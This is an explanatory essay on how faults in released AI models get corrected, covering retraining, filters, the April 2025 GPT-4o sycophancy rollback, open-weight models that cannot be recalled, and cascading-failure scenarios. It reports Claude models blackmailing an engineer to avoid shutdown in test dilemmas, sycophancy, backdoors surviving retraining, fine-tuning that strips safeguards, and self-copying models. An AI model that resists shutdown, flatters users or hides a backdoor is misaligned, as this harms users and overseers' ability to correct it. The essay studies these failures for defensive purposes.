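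The examples don't justify patching less. A workaround fails if someone later changes the firewall rule or reconnects the machine. Attackers also keep using flaws for years after a patch comes out, so most of a patch's protection comes after the first day. Behaviour-blocking software needs frequent updates of its own, including the file that crashed 8.5 million machines.

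## Whether fixes to released AI models reach the copies in use

A programmer repaired the hypothetical file-sharing program by adding one missing check. A fault in a language model usually can't be fixed by correcting a line of code, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted together. The developer can rarely identify the few that cause a particular fault.

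A developer can retrain the model by showing it examples of better behaviour or rewarding better answers until the parameters shift. Testers then have to judge the result by putting many questions to the new version and counting the bad answers, whereas Rescorla needed only one overlong message to tell whether a server had the OpenSSL patch.

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads requests to a model or its answers and blocks some of them without changing the model's parameters. It protects only the copies whose requests or answers pass through it, just as the firewall rules that stopped WannaCry protected only the machines behind them.

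The developer can also change the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This takes minutes, but models don't follow instructions perfectly, and users can sometimes persuade them to ignore the prompt. Finally, the developer can withdraw the model or go back to an earlier version, losing whatever the newer one did better.

### Whether a fix works beyond its test cases

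A patch that adds the right check closes the hole for every overlong file name, including names nobody tested, whereas retraining a model may fix its behavior only in situations similar to the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. The models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

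In an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, training on about 10,000 transcripts of a model declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the model also explained its values lowered it to about 3%, and almost three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%.

But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model with such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A fix like this can leave a developer worse informed, because the test no longer reveals a fault that remains elsewhere. Equifax had a similar problem when its scanners failed to find vulnerable copies of Struts.

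Another kind of training carried over better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. A model trained on about 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations did as well on the original test as one trained on 85 million tokens of near-copies of that test, and it also did best in an audit.

In August 2026, Anthropic published more encouraging results. Its researchers had Claude look for training methods to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, in other models. The methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best also worked on tests Claude had not seen during the research and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

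Hidden tests of deception still measure only deception, however, so these results don't show that fixing one failure prevents a different one. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to check a fix.

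### OpenAI's rollback of April 2025

A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's servers, and people use it over the internet, so the developer can replace it for everyone without asking them to install anything. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users excessively, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and, for the last row, The Decoder (2025).

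| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 | Free users have the previous version back, with paying users due to follow later that day |

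OpenAI took about three days to release the first partial remedy and about five to complete the full one. The rollback itself took only about 24 hours, which OpenAI needed to keep the service stable. For known exploited flaws in ordinary software, Moody's reported a median of 87 days.

OpenAI's tests before release had missed the fault. The update combined several changes that each looked good on its own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A staged rollout catches only the faults that someone measures, and users' approval was a poor measure of flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the measured results. It had no test for flattery in its release process and added one afterwards.

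### Old versions that customers want to keep

Some customers avoid updates to hosted models. A company that has tested its product with one version may not want the model's answers to change suddenly, so developers sell access to fixed versions identified by date. A customer using one avoids a bad update like the one in April 2025, but misses improvements to the model until it switches versions. The developer can still put a new filter in front of the old version, since both run on its servers.

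Retirement dates limit this delay. Anthropic, for example, promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On the retirement date, all customers lose access to the old version, whether or not they are ready to switch. Makers of ordinary software can't force customers off an old version this way, because unsupported programs keep running.

But users may resist a forced replacement. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users had grown attached to the older model's manner and objected. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI could have removed the model at any time, but commercial pressure kept it available for another six months.

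### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A developer can also remove a hosted model without replacing it. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic disabled all access to both models late that evening.

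The government had not asked for such a broad shutdown. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A company that can't tell which users are foreign has to cut off everyone to comply.

*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations before lifting the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the end of the controls on 30 June and had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July. Customers had been without Fable 5 for about 19 days.

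The episode shows that a company can cut off all access to a hosted model in an evening. The order concerned who could use the models, so Anthropic didn't have to diagnose a fault or decide whether it was serious enough to justify a shutdown. In an emergency, those steps could take longer than the shutdown itself.

### Models on phones and customers' own servers

When a model runs on a phone or laptop, its updates usually depend on the company that controls the operating system or the browser. Apple ships the language model on its devices with system updates, so a fix may not arrive until the owner installs one. Google's Chrome browser downloads and updates its built-in model in the background, so a fix can arrive without the owner noticing. Neither company can update a device that is too old for the new version or no longer connects to the internet.

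Programs built on such a model can add delay. Apple lets programmers train an adapter, a small add-on that specialises its model for one task. Each adapter works with only one version of the model, so programmers have to train a new one when Apple changes the model. This resembles the upstream patch gap that Project Zero described.

When an organisation runs a model on its own servers, its staff normally decide when to replace it. They have to know which version each application uses, test the new one, and often adjust the instructions they wrote for the old one. Testing matters because a new version may be safer overall but worse at the organisation's particular task, though this risk is also a common excuse for never completing the replacement.

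### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can release a corrected version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded and usually doesn't know where they are.

Users also make new versions of a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data, or by compressing it, which means storing each parameter less precisely. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 makes the file about a quarter of the size. People then share these versions under new names and make more versions from them. For the original developer's fix to reach each derived version, someone has to repeat the fine-tuning or compression on the corrected model, test the result and persuade users to switch.

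A model made by retraining another can inherit the original's flaws and lose its fixes. In 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to misread American traffic signs that carried a particular mark, then retrained it on Swedish signs. The fault survived, and the mark reduced the retrained network's accuracy by about 25% on average. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on harmless data could make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, so a company could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

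Downloads give a rough idea of how long old models stay in use. In 2025 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, still counted millions of downloads a month of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, so this doesn't mean that millions of people were running it. Many people also want GPT-2 for research or small tasks. The count also excludes copies that people downloaded earlier and kept.

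In a November report, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) examined the use of Chinese models by American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb's customer support assistant uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. The models run on a US-based provider's servers, so Alibaba can't repair or withdraw those copies.

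The committees' chairmen compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion replacement programme. They write that replacing a model can take months. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing such models across the country could take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The cost may be lower than the comparison suggests, because replacing a model doesn't require work on radio towers. But the chairmen are right that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a supplier can build a renamed copy into its product without telling customers. American open-weight models present the same difficulty. A model's national origin affects whether the government trusts its developer, but not who can update a downloaded copy.

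### A lag of four to seven months in cyber skills

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how long open-weight models take to match the cyber skills of leading hosted models. Researchers gave the models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them in simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well on the tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In the networks, it got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

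AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. The comparison covers only two recent open models, and AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from few networks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months for AI capabilities in general.

AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large advance that Mythos Preview made in April 2026. According to the House committees, an American developer found in September, about five months later, that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees add that someone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

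If a developer holds back a dangerous hosted model, the lag is roughly the time defenders have before others can download something similar. Under the simple patching model with Moody's median of 87 days, 38% of the known exploited flaws disclosed at the start of the lag would still be unpatched after four months, and 18% after seven. Defenders can do much in that time, but many slow patchers would still be exposed when the similar model becomes downloadable.

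### The case for open weights

A model that its developer can't change also has advantages. AISI calls open-weight models a dependable base because providers can't alter or retire them. Downloaded models did not suddenly become more flattering in April 2025, and no export order could switch off a copy on an organisation's own server in June 2026. A hospital that has spent months validating one version may reasonably want these guarantees.

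Local copies can also keep confidential data away from the model's provider. AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research, and outside researchers can use that access to find faults that the developer missed or preferred not to publicise. Users who find a fault can retrain their own copy or add a filter without waiting for the developer.

The House committee chairmen investigating DoorDash acknowledged that companies choose Chinese open-weight models for their price, as well as their capabilities and room for customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). AISI estimated that tasks both models always solved cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 each with Opus 4.6, at the developers' advertised prices.

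These advantages mostly go to the person running the model, while misuse may harm other people. A hospital can keep a harmless old model for years without endangering anyone else, but criminals can also keep a model that can write exploits for years. This is a good reason to judge each release by what the model can do, instead of treating open weights as good or bad in general.

### Flaws in the software that runs models

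A model's weights are a large file of numbers, and a server needs other programs to load them and answer requests. These programs have vulnerabilities and need patches like any other software. In May 2024, the security firm Wiz told the makers of Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, that the program did not check a value in files it downloaded. An attacker could use this flaw to overwrite other files on the server and run commands.

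Within days, Ollama's developers released a patch that made the program check the value. In June, Wiz was still finding many servers on the public internet running older versions. Replacing the model on such a server would not have helped, and installing the patch would not have changed the model's behaviour, so an organisation has to keep track of updates to both the model and the software that runs it. For a hosted model, the provider has to patch that software, and its customers can't see how long that takes.

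### A plan for correcting hosted models

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out how a developer should respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous. They list five kinds of restriction:

1. Block particular users.
2. Limit how often people can use the model.
3. Remove or restrict capabilities, for example by filtering its answers.
4. Prohibit some uses, such as high-stakes ones.
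5. Shut the model down.

These measures limit the harm while the developer works on a repair, as a firewall does while an operator waits for a patch, but they don't fix the model.

The plan has four stages: preparation, monitoring, restriction, and recovery. In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises its hourly limit on customer requests. This makes it practical to run AI agents for long periods, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company learns of this from journalists and restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It needs several months to identify the attackers and add safeguards before it can raise the limit again.

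O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide before an emergency who can order restrictions on a model and what would trigger them. They also want customers to have a fallback and contracts to permit a sudden loss of service. They exclude open-weight models because nobody could enforce most of the restrictions on them.

Developers have since adopted many of the individual measures. OpenAI and Anthropic ban accounts for misuse, limit how much customers can use their models, and filter some dangerous requests. There is less public evidence that they have adopted the whole plan. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the recommendations but did not report that anyone had followed them. In April 2025, OpenAI could quickly restore an old version, but it had not tested for the fault beforehand.

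Some of the plan is also now law. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider of an open-weight model could take down its own download page, but could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

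### Could an AI failure spread like Slammer?

Slammer infected nearly every vulnerable machine before anyone could respond. O'Brien and colleagues note that their own plan faces several difficulties, including that automated systems can fail rapidly. In the essay *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how this might happen on a large scale. In his scenario, society has handed many decisions to AI systems. A shock such as a war or a cyberattack puts a few of them in situations unlike their training, and they start to fail. Their failures make conditions less familiar for other systems, which fail in turn. People may be unable to recover if they depend too heavily on these systems by then.

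A failing model could also copy itself to other machines, but it would spread much more slowly than Slammer because models are so large. The times below assume a 100-megabit-per-second link with no other traffic.

| What has to travel | Size | Time to send one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 404 bytes | 32 microseconds |
| A small model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each | 4 gigabytes | 5 minutes |
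| A large model with 700 billion parameters at 8 bits each | 700 gigabytes | 16 hours |

A data centre with links 100 times as fast could send the large model in about nine minutes. The receiving machine would also need enough memory and processing power to run the model, which usually means graphics processors that most office computers don't have. Slammer could run on any machine with the vulnerable database program. Guan and colleagues' AI worm took about a day and a half to double.

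An attacker could avoid these limits by spreading a small program that sends prompts to a hosted model. The program could spread quickly, but it would depend on an account that the provider could close.

The speed at which a fault spreads matters less if the copies that contain it are already in use. Every user of a hosted model may be using the same version, so a prompt that makes it misbehave for one user will probably work for others. A fault that depends on the date would appear in every copy at once, so defenders would have no spread to interrupt. CrowdStrike's failure is a closer parallel than the Slammer worm, because the company's normal updates delivered the faulty file to millions of machines.

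Once a bad hosted update has reached everyone, it does harm at a roughly steady rate, so halving the reaction time halves the harm. By contrast, early in a worm outbreak, the number of infected machines grows by a factor of $e^{\beta\tau}$ during a reaction time of $\tau$. If that factor is 10,000, halving the reaction time reduces it to 100. Christiano's chain of failures would behave more like the worm, because each failure helps to cause others.

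The developer of a hosted model can switch it off centrally, which nobody could do with Slammer. But someone must first notice the problem and decide to act, which took OpenAI about three days even though the fault was visible in ordinary conversations. An automatic shutdown would be faster, but a false alarm could interrupt thousands of businesses at once. Exempting emergency services, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, would reduce that harm, but it would also leave a faulty model running where its mistakes might matter most.

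With open-weight models, each operator would have to shut down its own copies. Copies with different training and instructions may not all fail in the same way, which offers some protection. But the traffic-sign experiment shows that a hidden fault can survive retraining, so an operator can't assume that its customised copy is safe.

Fast failures among automated systems have already happened in financial markets, though not with the kind of AI that Christiano had in mind. On 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell by 5 to 6% within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another's sales. An exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchange could use a simple automatic rule because it watched every trade in the contract and a short pause did little harm. A company that runs a hosted model can also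 see its own traffic, but nobody can see the traffic of all the open-weight copies on other people's servers.
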